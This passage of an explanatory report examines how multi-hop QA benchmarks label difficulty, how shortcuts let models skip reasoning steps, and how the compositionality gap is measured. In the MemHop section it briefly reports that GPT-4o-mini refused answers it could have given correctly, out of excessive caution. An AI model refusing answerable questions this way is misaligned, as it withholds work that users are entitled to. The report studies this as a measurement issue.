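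The MATH figure may understate how much the number of steps matters, because the sample included only problems from the dataset's highest difficulty level, which left less variation for the number of steps to explain. ARC doesn't have this limitation, since its questions cover several school grades, but its correlations with human measures were also weak.

Human and model difficulty sometimes agree. In *FrontierFinance*, expert times had a rank correlation of 0.67 with difficulty scores based entirely on language models' judgments. In the benchmark on Indian financial regulation, one reader without specialist training answered 60 questions and did worst on numerical reasoning, with 9 out of 16 correct. Numerical reasoning was also the worst category for the twelve models tested on the full benchmark.

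A mismatch matters when people use their own sense of difficulty to decide when to trust a system. An office that gave easy questions to a model and hard ones to its staff would have given the model the ball question.

### When the labels fail

At a minimum, systems should do worse on questions with harder labels. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the labels are sound, because circular labels pass automatically, but failing it suggests a problem with them. On *Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 235 questions about figures in scientific papers, eight models averaged 86.9% on easy questions, 49.7% on medium ones and 10.6% on hard ones. Every model's accuracy fell from easy to medium and again from medium to hard.

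The step-based labels on the Indian benchmark's 406 questions failed the test. As Rajveer Singh Pall, who built the benchmark, explains in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, easy questions required finding one statement in a passage. Medium ones required a calculation or reasoning across several clauses, and hard ones required complex arithmetic or several regulations. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models, the first three in this selection:

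| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 82.5% | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

The averages in the last row are almost identical, so the labels did not predict accuracy for these models as a group. Of the three steady declines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's is doubtful because Pall attributes it to the marking method, which compared the wording of each answer with a reference. When another language model marked the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 76.1% to 94.8%. All the figures in the table came from the wording comparison, so marking errors may have hidden some real differences between the strata.

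The number of steps didn't identify which questions would be hard for the models, even though the questions varied in difficulty. All twelve models answered the same 143 questions correctly, and none answered another five correctly. Average accuracy was 91.5% on questions about whether two passages contradict each other and 67.2% on numerical reasoning.

Pall suggests that the hard questions usually stated the links between regulations explicitly, so a model could follow a long chain from one to the next. Medium questions more often depended on one subtle clause, which a model could misread in a single step. Pall did not test this explanation separately. Pall reported the mismatch as a limitation instead of relabeling the questions to fit the results.

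## Reasoning depth: counting the steps a question needs

Step counts are among the most common difficulty labels, although they did not predict accuracy on the Indian regulation benchmark. Reasoning depth is the length of the shortest chain of dependent facts that leads from a question to its answer. One fact depends on another if it can't be looked up until the other is known. By this definition, the *Jaws* question has a depth of two.

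The word "shortest" matters because a question can have several routes to its answer. If a passage about *Jaws* gave its director's year of birth, a reader could answer in one step. *VIEW2SPACE* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning from several camera views of a scene, similarly defines its difficulty score as the minimum number of hops needed to reach the object the question asks about.

A question's depth can differ from the number of passages it needs. Comparing how many teams Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant played for may take two passages, but neither lookup depends on the other. Finding when Radiohead's singer was born takes two dependent steps, identifying Thom Yorke and then finding his date of birth, but one passage about him may contain both facts.

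Question length is no better a guide. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that HotpotQA's bridge questions range from 5 to 94 words, although all of them were meant to have two hops.

The number of written reasoning steps can also differ from a question's depth. A model may write ten lines about who directed *Jaws*, or answer a two-hop question without writing any steps. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with files on a personal computer, uses annotated steps to approximate depth. The most common counts are seven and eight, with 115 questions each. But a written step can be a plan or a check instead of a new fact, and the benchmark has a separate difficulty score because step counts don't fully capture how hard a question is.

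### Building a question with a known path

One way to control the number of hops is to start from a knowledge graph, a collection of people, places and things joined by named relations. A program picks a starting point, follows a set number of relations and asks about whatever it reaches. Zhu (2026), in *Profile-Graph Memory for LLM Agents*, used this method for MemHop, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about facts mentioned in long conversations. Its graphs describe small groups of invented people. One path is

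Alice → (roommate) Bob → (cooking teacher) Carol → (favorite cuisine) Italian

A language model turns the path into a question about the favorite cuisine of whoever taught Alice's roommate to cook. The program also saves the question for each step, so researchers can check where a system went wrong.

A question's wording can leave out steps that are in the path. If the language model had written "What is Carol's favorite cuisine?", the path would still have three steps but the question would need only one. To catch this, the auditor in *HopRefusalBench* (2026) counts a step only if the question forces the solver to take it.

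Another way is to join single-hop questions that already exist. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, did this with questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia. Each question came with an answer and a supporting passage. Two questions could be joined if:

- the first answer is a named entity that the second question mentions;
- the second answer does not appear in the first question;
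- the supporting passages are different.

For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. The second question contains Nujoma's name, the first does not contain Pohamba's, and the facts come from different passages. Replacing Nujoma's name in the second question with the description from the first gives "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

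Software checked that both mentions of a name had the same type and led to the same Wikipedia article. Human writers then rechecked the match and worded the combined question. Trivedi and colleagues linked more pairs to make questions with up to four hops. Of the 24,814 answerable questions, about 68% have two hops, 24% have three and 8% have four.

### How a composed question can need only one step

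Human writers wrote each HotpotQA question from two Wikipedia paragraphs and meant it to require both. In the dataset's standard reading test, a system receives those two paragraphs and eight others, called distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) measured how much of this test a system could do without combining paragraphs. They trained BERT, an early language model, to read each paragraph separately, propose an answer, and score how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. They took the final answer from the paragraph with the lowest score.

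This model scored 67.1 F1 even though it could not carry a fact from one paragraph to another. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8, on a different set of questions from the same benchmark. People often didn't need both supporting paragraphs either. On 200 bridge questions, they scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues removed one of the two supporting paragraphs.

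One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. A reader is meant to identify the animal as the bonobo, then look up its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the intended steps.

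Min and colleagues read 100 bridge questions and found that only 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractors were too weak to rule out a one-step answer, as in the bonobo question. Another 26 included a condition that wasn't needed to find the answer. For example, one asked which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company had only one founder. Eight were ordinary single-hop questions, and the last four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

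The 35 questions with weak distractors show that depth depends on the evidence as well as the question. Wikipedia has articles on many animals, so the bonobo question might need both steps if the evidence were all of Wikipedia. The one-paragraph model fell to about 38 F1 when it had to search Wikipedia, but much of that drop came from failed searches. Min and colleagues also replaced the distractors with paragraphs likely to mislead the model. Its score fell to 46.8, then recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on distractors of the new kind.

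Current language models can also answer from memory. In one example from *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), a model given no passages correctly named the founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. In another, a model correctly said that the racing driver Mark Dismore was born in Hancock County, but when asked separately for his birthplace, it said the question was unanswerable. It had apparently picked the county from a paragraph about the city of Greenfield.

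A calculation from Trivedi and colleagues explains why shortcuts can have a greater advantage on deeper questions. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, so it completes all k steps with probability p^k. Suppose it can also answer the last step without the earlier results, with a probability r that does not shrink as k grows. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, completing every step succeeds 81% of the time at two hops, 73% at three and 66% at four, where the shortcut succeeds more often. A benchmark therefore rewards completing every step only if r is below p^k.

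### Removing shortcuts and testing for them

Trivedi and colleagues tried to reduce r before they combined any questions. They first removed questions that models could answer without a passage. In the Namibia example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" would be removed if a model could answer it from memory. They then masked the linking name in the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and gave models the supporting passage among nine distractors. They dropped the question if the models could still answer it. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed.

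They also kept questions, answers and supporting passages from the training set out of the test set, so that a model could not succeed by memorizing them. Each question came with 20 paragraphs. The distractors among these were supporting paragraphs for other questions, which made them harder to dismiss.

The filters had a large effect. A model that read one paragraph at a time scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. It would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue without the masking and memory tests, and 85.1 without the separation of training and test material. Still, 32.0 is well above zero. The models used for filtering also date from 2021 or earlier, so a newer model may easily answer from memory the questions they could not answer.

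Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *REALHOP* with three recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. For each question a model answered correctly, they removed the evidence for one hop at a time and asked again. Their measure, the behavioral necessity rate, is the share of these removals that made the model fail, averaged over questions. If a model still answers a three-hop question correctly after two of the three removals, that question contributes one third.

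The average rate was 27.4% on MuSiQue, 16.6% on HotpotQA and 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop benchmark. Removing similar amounts of irrelevant text barely changed accuracy. The models could therefore usually answer without one of the facts a question was supposed to require. The other 72.6% of MuSiQue's hops may still be necessary, since a model may have remembered the missing fact and combined it with the rest. Tao and colleagues note that the measure does not show what happens inside the model.

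They then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions, replacing real names with invented ones so that models could not recall the answers, and adding complete false paths to other answers of the same kind. The average necessity rate rose to 94.4%. In a closer analysis of 73 questions, the invented names and rewritten evidence raised the rate from 23.3% to 57.9%, and the false paths raised it to 91.3%, which suggests that both memory and a lack of convincing alternatives had allowed shortcuts. The three recent models still answered 82.8% of the rebuilt questions correctly, down from 94.9%, but blocking shortcuts lowered the accuracy of six older models from 65.5% to 19.5%.

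Another test keeps all the supporting passages but splits them into groups. A model answers from each group separately, and researchers combine the results. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines cheatability as the F1 score on this test divided by the F1 score with all the passages together. A model that scores 76 on the test and 80 with all the passages together has a cheatability of 95%.

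The ratio reached 96.7% for MultiHop-RAG but never exceeded 23.6% for CRUMQs, the questions that Liu, Li and colleagues built from groups of two to six chunks of text. Some of the text came from recent articles that models were unlikely to have seen in training. CRUMQs were also much harder, with a top F1 of 31.9 against 84.4 for MultiHop-RAG, but difficulty alone would not lower the ratio, because the normal score is its denominator. The hop counts are less certain, because Liu, Li and colleagues checked them by having a language model explain each answer and discarding questions whose explanations did not have the intended number of hops.

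### Whether more hops make a question harder

When shortcuts are blocked, accuracy often falls as the number of hops increases. Yun and colleagues replaced the facts in MuSiQue questions with invented ones and added false chains. GPT-3.5 Turbo's exact-match score was 34.8% at two hops, 30.1% at three and 20.5% at four. LLaMA-3-8B's score fell from 20.9% to 15.5% and then 7.4%. But the questions had one false chain per hop, so the added false chains may explain some of the decline. Liu, Li and colleagues likewise found that systems gave fewer acceptable responses as the number of hops in CRUMQs rose.

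On the original MuSiQue, whether scores fell as hops increased depended on the system. One model, which split each question into steps and answered them in order, had an F1 of 57.9 at two hops, 47.9 at three and 28.1 at four. Another, which read all the paragraphs and answered directly, scored about 42 at every hop count. By the calculation above, a model that relied on shortcuts would show this flat score, but it could have other explanations.

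*AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark on networks of scientific citations, varied depth separately from the number of papers a question asks for. It grouped 1,011 questions by how many of 19 models answered them correctly. The easiest group contained 58.9% of one-step questions about a single paper, but only 21.3% of two-step questions about several papers. Changing only the depth or only the number of papers gave intermediate difficulty, so two-step questions about one paper were not clearly harder than one-step questions about several.

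In MemHop, accuracy dips unusually at two hops. Zhu gave GPT-4o-mini oracle evidence, meaning only the sentences with the facts it needed, so a failed search could not cause errors. Accuracy was 97.6% at one hop, 78.8% at two, 84.0% at three, 87.2% at four and 88.3% at five. The rise from two hops to three could be chance, since those groups have 250 and 200 questions and the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. But accuracy across all questions with three to five hops was about 86%, and the gap between that and two-hop accuracy is harder to attribute to chance.

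Zhu suggests that the model treated two-hop questions as simple lookups and refused to answer when it was unsure, whereas longer wording prompted it to reason. The evidence for this is mixed. Zhu's own memory system showed a similar dip at two hops, scoring 74.8% there and 81.0% at three hops. It refused nine of the 250 two-hop questions and three of the 200 three-hop questions, so fewer refusals explain only about 2 points of the 6-point gain, and fewer wrong answers explain the rest. But telling GPT-4o-mini to commit to an answer raised its overall accuracy with oracle evidence from 87.2% to 95.5%, so excessive caution did make it miss many correct answers.

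Sometimes the individual steps are harder than combining them. *SpatialChain* (2026) tests models on where objects are in pictures. Accuracy averaged 1.9 percentage points higher on its 509 multi-hop questions than on its 385 single-hop ones, probably because the models had more trouble recognizing each spatial relation than combining several.

How the hops depend on each other also matters. One three-hop question in MuSiQue asks what currency people use where Billy Giles died. The intended route is a straight chain from Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, then to the pound sterling. Another three-hop question asks when the company that McDonaldization is named after opened its first branch in the country where Horndean is. A reader can identify McDonald's and England in either order but needs both to look up the opening date, so the longest chain of dependent hops is two.

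Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on all 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set. The model reasoned step by step ten times per question, and they kept its most common answer. Separating their published averages by hops and shape gives these approximate scores:

| Hops | Shape | Questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Straight | 1,252 | 72% |
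| 3 | Straight | 568 | 70% |
| 3 | Branching | 192 | 58% |
| 4 | Straight | 246 | 66% |
| 4 | Branching | 159 | 45% |

Adding two hops to a straight chain lowered the score by about 6 points, while branching lowered it by 12 points at three hops and 21 at four. Straight four-hop questions were easier than branching three-hop ones. Judging by its stated criteria, the paper classifies the straight four-hop questions as "complex tree". The other six answering methods also did better on straight four-hop questions than on branching ones.

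A related experiment by Liu, Fu and Wu suggests one reason. They asked models to write out the steps of three-hop questions and the links between them. Llama 3.1 70B found about 72% of the intermediate steps in both straight and branching chains, but it recovered 52% of the links in straight chains and only 37% in branching ones. It seems to have had trouble tracking which earlier result each step required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89% of the links in straight chains and 86% in branching ones.

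Branching does not always make questions harder. 2WikiMultiHopQA has four-step questions with two parallel chains, such as which of two films has the older director. Llama 3.1 70B answered 97.6% of these exactly right but did worse on the benchmark's shorter straight chains. Liu, Fu and Wu attribute this to the rigid template of the four-step questions. A guess is also right half the time when a question names both possible answers.

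Researchers who rewrite a benchmark therefore need to preserve the structure of each question's reasoning as well as its hop count. The method in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) extracts a graph of the reasoning before and after each rewrite and discards the new question if the structure has changed.

### What a hop label establishes

A three-hop label means that the benchmark's makers know of one three-step route to the answer. To prove that no shorter route exists, they would have to check every passage the system could use and everything the model remembers. If the intended route works, this design label sets an upper limit on the question's depth. Even MuSiQue's question about Billy Giles has a shorter route, since someone who knows that people in Belfast use the pound can skip the step that identifies Northern Ireland. Questions with shortcuts are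 in effect mislabeled, and like other labeling errors, they can shrink the measured gap between strata.

Researchers can use hop labels to report that a system did worse on questions designed to need more steps. They cannot conclude from a correct answer that the system took those steps, or from a wrong one that it failed to combine the facts. Three-hop questions in different benchmarks may also differ in difficulty, because one hop can be harder than another. *VIEW2SPACE* counts identifying an object in an image as a hop, and cautions that working out a camera's rotation and finding how two objects relate may each count as one hop despite differing in difficulty. Removing evidence, as Tao and colleagues did, can support a stronger claim about what an answer depended on, but only for the models and passages tested.

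## When a system knows the parts but fails the combined question

A system can miss a multi-hop question because it lacks one of the facts or because it fails to combine them. To find out which, researchers also ask for each fact separately. For the *Jaws* question, they would ask who directed the film and when Steven Spielberg was born. If the system answers both correctly but gives the wrong year for the combined question, it probably had the facts and failed to combine them. Researchers call this failure the compositionality gap, but they use the name for three different quantities.

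### Three quantities with one name

Suppose researchers test a system on 1,000 two-hop questions and on the 2,000 single-hop questions that make them up. For 900 of the two-hop questions, the system answers both parts correctly. It answers the combined question correctly in 540 of those cases and fails in the other 360. Those 360 failures are 36% of all the two-hop questions, but 40% of the ones whose parts it answered correctly.

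Other researchers report the raw drop, which is single-hop accuracy minus multi-hop accuracy. Suppose that for each of the remaining 100 questions, the system gets one part right and fails the combined question. Its single-hop accuracy is then 1,900 out of 2,000, or 95%. Its multi-hop accuracy is 54%, so the raw drop is 41 points.

The three figures are close for this system, but they move apart for one that knows fewer facts. In the table, system A is the one above. System B knows both parts of only 400 questions and one part of each of the others:

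| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 900 | 400 |
| Combined question also right | 540 | 240 |
| Raw drop | 41 points | 46 points |
| Failures among all questions | 36% | 16% |
| Failures among questions with both parts right | 40% | 40% |

B looks worse than A at combining facts when measured by the raw drop. It looks much better when measured by the share of all questions, but only because it answered both parts correctly less often. The conditional share, which is the compositionality gap in the strict sense, is the same for both systems. Each fails two in five of the combined questions whose parts it answers correctly.

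Published definitions of this gap vary. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines it in the text as a share of all examples, but its graph comparing models shows the share among examples in which the model answered every part correctly.

Even the strict measure can mislead researchers comparing systems, because it scores each system only on the questions whose parts that system can answer. B's 400 questions are probably about better-known things than A's 900, and well-known facts may be easier to combine. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the two systems only on questions whose parts both can answer.

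### What independent errors predict

Some of the raw drop in accuracy on multi-hop questions would occur even if a system always combined facts correctly. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four steps of a four-hop question right 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. A fall from 95% on single-hop questions to 81% on four-hop questions is therefore not evidence that the system has separate difficulty combining facts. If it scored 60% on the four-hop questions, only the 21 points below 81% would need another explanation.

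If errors were independent, GPT-4o-mini's one-hop accuracy with oracle evidence in Zhu's MemHop results would imply 95.3% accuracy at two hops and 88.6% at five. Its two-hop score was 16 points below this baseline, which suggests that it often failed to combine facts even on the shortest multi-hop questions. Its five-hop score almost exactly matched the baseline, so the longest questions showed no detectable failure of this kind.

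Errors are rarely independent, though. If a system's mistakes cluster on obscure subjects, several will fall within the same question, and more than 81% of four-hop questions will be free of mistakes. The true baseline is then higher, so the simple calculation understates how often the system fails to combine what it knows.

The strict gap leaves out questions with a wrong part, but this only partly avoids the problem, because a system can answer a part correctly once and miss it the next time. If a system gets each of two facts right in 90% of attempts, it may answer both correctly when asked separately but will have both right in only 81% of attempts at the combined question. Researchers would then measure a gap of 19 percentage points even if the system combines facts perfectly.

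### Where the claim of near-perfect single-hop scores comes from

In *GRADE*, Lee and colleagues write that the best RAG systems have "near-perfect performance" on conventional single-hop benchmarks but do significantly worse when they must combine facts or documents. Their own questions have two to five hops, so their experiments can't test the claim about single-hop performance, and neither of the two other papers they cite establishes it.

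In *HopRAG*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a retriever that follows links between passages. They tested it only on the multi-hop benchmarks HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. With GPT-4o as the reader, exact match averaged 36.2% with an ordinary embedding-based retriever and 55.1% with theirs. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but without a single-hop benchmark, they don't measure how much accuracy drops when a question requires combining facts.

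The other is *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 models on 971 generated chemistry questions with one to four hops, both from memory and with oracle evidence. Given the evidence, models that reasoned before answering were only slightly less accurate on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones, and their accuracy stayed roughly constant as hops were added. Models that didn't reason first also did better on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones.

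Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had the highest overall score with evidence, at 84.4%. If its accuracy fell only slightly from single-hop to multi-hop questions, as was the general pattern, its single-hop accuracy must also have been well short of perfect. Khodadad and colleagues had removed every question that all the models missed. This raised the scores and could have hidden a larger drop if most of the removed questions were multi-hop.

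*GRADE* therefore gives little support for its claim. Later experiments do show models answering questions about single facts almost perfectly but often failing questions that combine two of them, mostly when the models have to answer without writing any steps.

### Known facts, combined without written steps

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the first test, the prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes with two-letter names. The model had to name a node exactly one, two or three links away from a starting node.

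Three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, named a direct neighbour correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but a node two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. If their errors at each link were independent, they would have scored at least 98% on the two-link questions. Nodes in these networks averaged about three links, so by a rough calculation a random pick would be right one time in seven, and the lowest score was no better than guessing. The other 12 models followed the same pattern.

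This kind of second hop is unusually demanding because the model must also check that the node has no direct link to the start. The second test used real facts from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things; the *Jaws* question is one example. Detkov and colleagues asked each model for every fact separately and left out any chain with a fact the model got wrong. They also removed chains in which non-neighbouring entities had a direct link in Wikidata, since that link might allow a shortcut.

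When the three large models had to rely on memory, they answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%. On questions with four or more hops, they answered at most 12% correctly.

The same models answered 100% of two-hop questions when the prompt contained the facts. For this test, the researchers replaced all the names with invented ones, so that memory could not help, and added 16 false chains with the same relations. All three models still scored at least 94% at three hops. Kimi's score fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. These results are more relevant to RAG than the ones from memory. They suggest that a large model with the right passages can usually manage two or three hops without reasoning, but has trouble with longer chains.

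Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't help every model. *GRADE*'s claim fits small models better than large ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, then states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group, so a random guess among the three years is right a third of the time. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens, could not reliably do better than guessing. Models seem to learn to combine facts within a prompt late in training or at larger sizes.

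A small model's wrong answer can also show how far it got through the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports results for three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions. The models recalled 19 or 20 of the 20 facts for each hop but answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions correctly. A typical error was to give the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

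Leading commercial models also struggle to combine facts from memory when they can't reason. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that link facts unlikely to appear together, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
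|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. No model scored much above chance at four hops. The Gemini figures are the least certain because that model's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of its answer and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong.

For the Opus 4 and Gemini results, the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the question, which added no information but gave the models more computation before they had to answer. Without the counting, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions.

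Combining two facts is much easier when neither depends on the other. When asked to add two numbers from memory, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Opus 4.5 85.7%. This supports defining reasoning depth by dependent steps. How well known the facts are also matters, at least for some models. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% on a set of better-known facts, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

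### Checking that the knowledge is stable

Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish failures to combine facts from failures caused by unreliable knowledge. They built 390 questions about the dates of historical events. Before each question, a model had to pass two tests: answering several rewordings of every required fact correctly and consistently, and answering each part of the question on its own. They then counted how often a model that passed both tests still failed the combined question.

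The first gate removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed the second gate, so a study that tested each part only once would have included many facts the model didn't reliably get right.

The simplest combined questions asked which of two events came first, with the events more than 50 years apart. Three models with similar factual knowledge did very differently on them:

| Model | Main method of later training | Factual questions answered reliably | Combined questions failed |
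|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards for correct answers | 87.7% | 0 of 17 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human preferences | 89.9% | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | Imitating written reasoning | 88.0% | 9 of 19 (47%) |

DeepHermes-3 did about as well as a coin toss at ordering dates it knew. The samples are small, but a difference as large as that between 0 failures in 17 questions and 9 in 19 would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The difference between 0 in 17 and 3 in 25 could easily be chance. A true failure rate of almost 20% could also produce no failures in 17 questions.

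The models differ in origin as well as training, so Yu and colleagues also trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same questions. Before this training, the model failed 69.8% of the questions that combined four facts. Rewarding correct answers lowered the failure rate to 24.5%, while training on written reasoning raised it to 76.9%. Factual reliability changed by less than 4 points in both cases. This is good evidence that failures to know facts and failures to combine them can need different remedies, which is one reason to report strata separately.

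The improvement didn't extend far beyond the training questions. Training with rewards on two-fact and four-fact questions lowered the failure rate on eight-fact questions only from 81.1% to 74.2%. Longer training that included eight-fact questions lowered it to 36.0%.

Depth in this benchmark is the number of facts a question combines, not the number of dependent steps. The kind of combination mattered as much as the number of facts. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 5 of 13 questions (38.5%) about which events happened after a given date, and 13 of 14 questions (92.9%) that required putting four events in order. The ordering task has 24 possible answers, and one misplaced event makes the whole answer wrong.

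In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given all the facts in the prompt, using invented families, places and numbers. It passed the check on individual parts in only 36 of 165 cases. It then failed the combined question in 28 of those 36 cases (78%) according to the paper's results for separate tasks, although the paper gives a total of 88.9%. Either result is far worse than the perfect two-hop scores in *ImplicitHop*, but this model is much smaller and the tasks included working out positions and numerical offsets.

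### Why two known facts may not combine

Most explanations start from the fact that a language model passes its input up through a stack of layers once for every word or part of a word it writes. If it answers the *Jaws* question immediately, the lower layers must identify Spielberg early enough for the layers above them to find his year of birth. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and identifies the second step as the bottleneck.

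In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of this failure by training an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts. They taught it every individual fact and some two-hop combinations. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, it always failed, even though it knew both facts.

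They argue that training on single facts teaches the upper layers to pass facts on, not to look them up. Training text about Spielberg's birth includes his name, so the lower layers can find the year and the upper layers only need to pass it on. The *Jaws* question doesn't name him. The model identifies him partway through its layers, so the upper layers have to look up the year, which they haven't learned to do.

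Two changes supported this account by substantially improving accuracy on the questions the model had failed. One trained the upper layers to look up facts from the model's internal representation of an entity. The other ran the same layers twice, so the layers that find the first answer could also find the second.

Exposure in training may matter for the same reason. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in combined statements, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend. The rest appeared only in separate biographies.

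A model could answer 97% of one-hop questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions about people who appeared only in biographies. The researchers tried nine ways of adding statements that combined facts about other people. The best raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about those other people to 76%, but none helped with the people who appeared only in biographies. Three-hop accuracy stayed near 1% for everyone, so the models seem to have learned to combine facts about particular people without learning a general method.

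Experiments on pretrained models fit this pattern. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes teaching invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could not combine two new facts, but they could sometimes combine a new fact with one they already knew, which had presumably appeared in many contexts during their original training.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) adds evidence from larger models. After changing a stored fact, the researchers checked whether the model's internal state for the bridge entity resembled the new entity or the old one. With three of the editing methods tested, the models answered 36% to 45% of two-hop questions correctly when that state mostly resembled the new entity, and 14% to 24% otherwise.

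A model can also lose the ability to combine facts after learning it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed a model that answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly when they trained it to predict only the answers. When they trained it to predict every word, as developers normally do, its accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, even though the model could still recall both facts.

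These explanations are based mainly on small models and artificial facts, and they don't cover every correct answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as it gave the birth years of film directors, the same task as the *Jaws* question. When the model answered correctly, they usually found no trace of the director's name in its intermediate layers. The model may have learned to go directly from a film to a year, which would let it answer correctly without combining two facts.

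### How much of the gap remains when models reason

Writing out the steps should remove most of the difficulty, because once a model has written "Steven Spielberg", finding his year of birth is an ordinary single-hop lookup. It did so for at least one leading model, Opus 4.5. With reasoning on, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions with two to four hops, and more than 95% at each hop count. Without reasoning, it scored below 31% on two-hop questions.

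Opus 4.5 also answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly. If its errors were independent, it would answer between 98.8% and 99.4% of the combined questions correctly, which leaves only 2 or 3 points of the gap unexplained. The questions used a limited set of templates and facts the model knew well, so this result shows how well it combines known facts, not how well it would do on a difficult search.

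More of the gap remained in the older models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested. DeepSeek-V3 failed 41% of the combined questions for which it got every part right, compared with 31% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same generation. The rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. Each reasoning model was limited to 2,000 reasoning tokens.

Some of those failures may be due to the scoring or the prompts. One of the four tasks was to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish. For "bogus", the reference answer was "auténtico", and exact-match scoring would reject any other suitable word. The models also had to infer each task from ten examples, without instructions, so some may have misunderstood what to combine.

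Longer reasoning helped Qwen3-8B on the historical questions too. With the ordinary prompt, which allowed one to four sentences of reasoning, the failure rate rose from 56.8% at four facts to 92.3% at eight. With up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, most of this apparent effect of depth disappeared, and the rate was 28.6% at four facts, 18.8% at six and 23.1% at eight.

The remaining failures were concentrated in questions about which events came after a given one. After long reasoning, Qwen3-8B failed 53.1% of these, but only 4.0% of the ordering questions. The wording may explain some of these failures. The published example asks which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215, and two of them did: the Black Death and the invention of the printing press.

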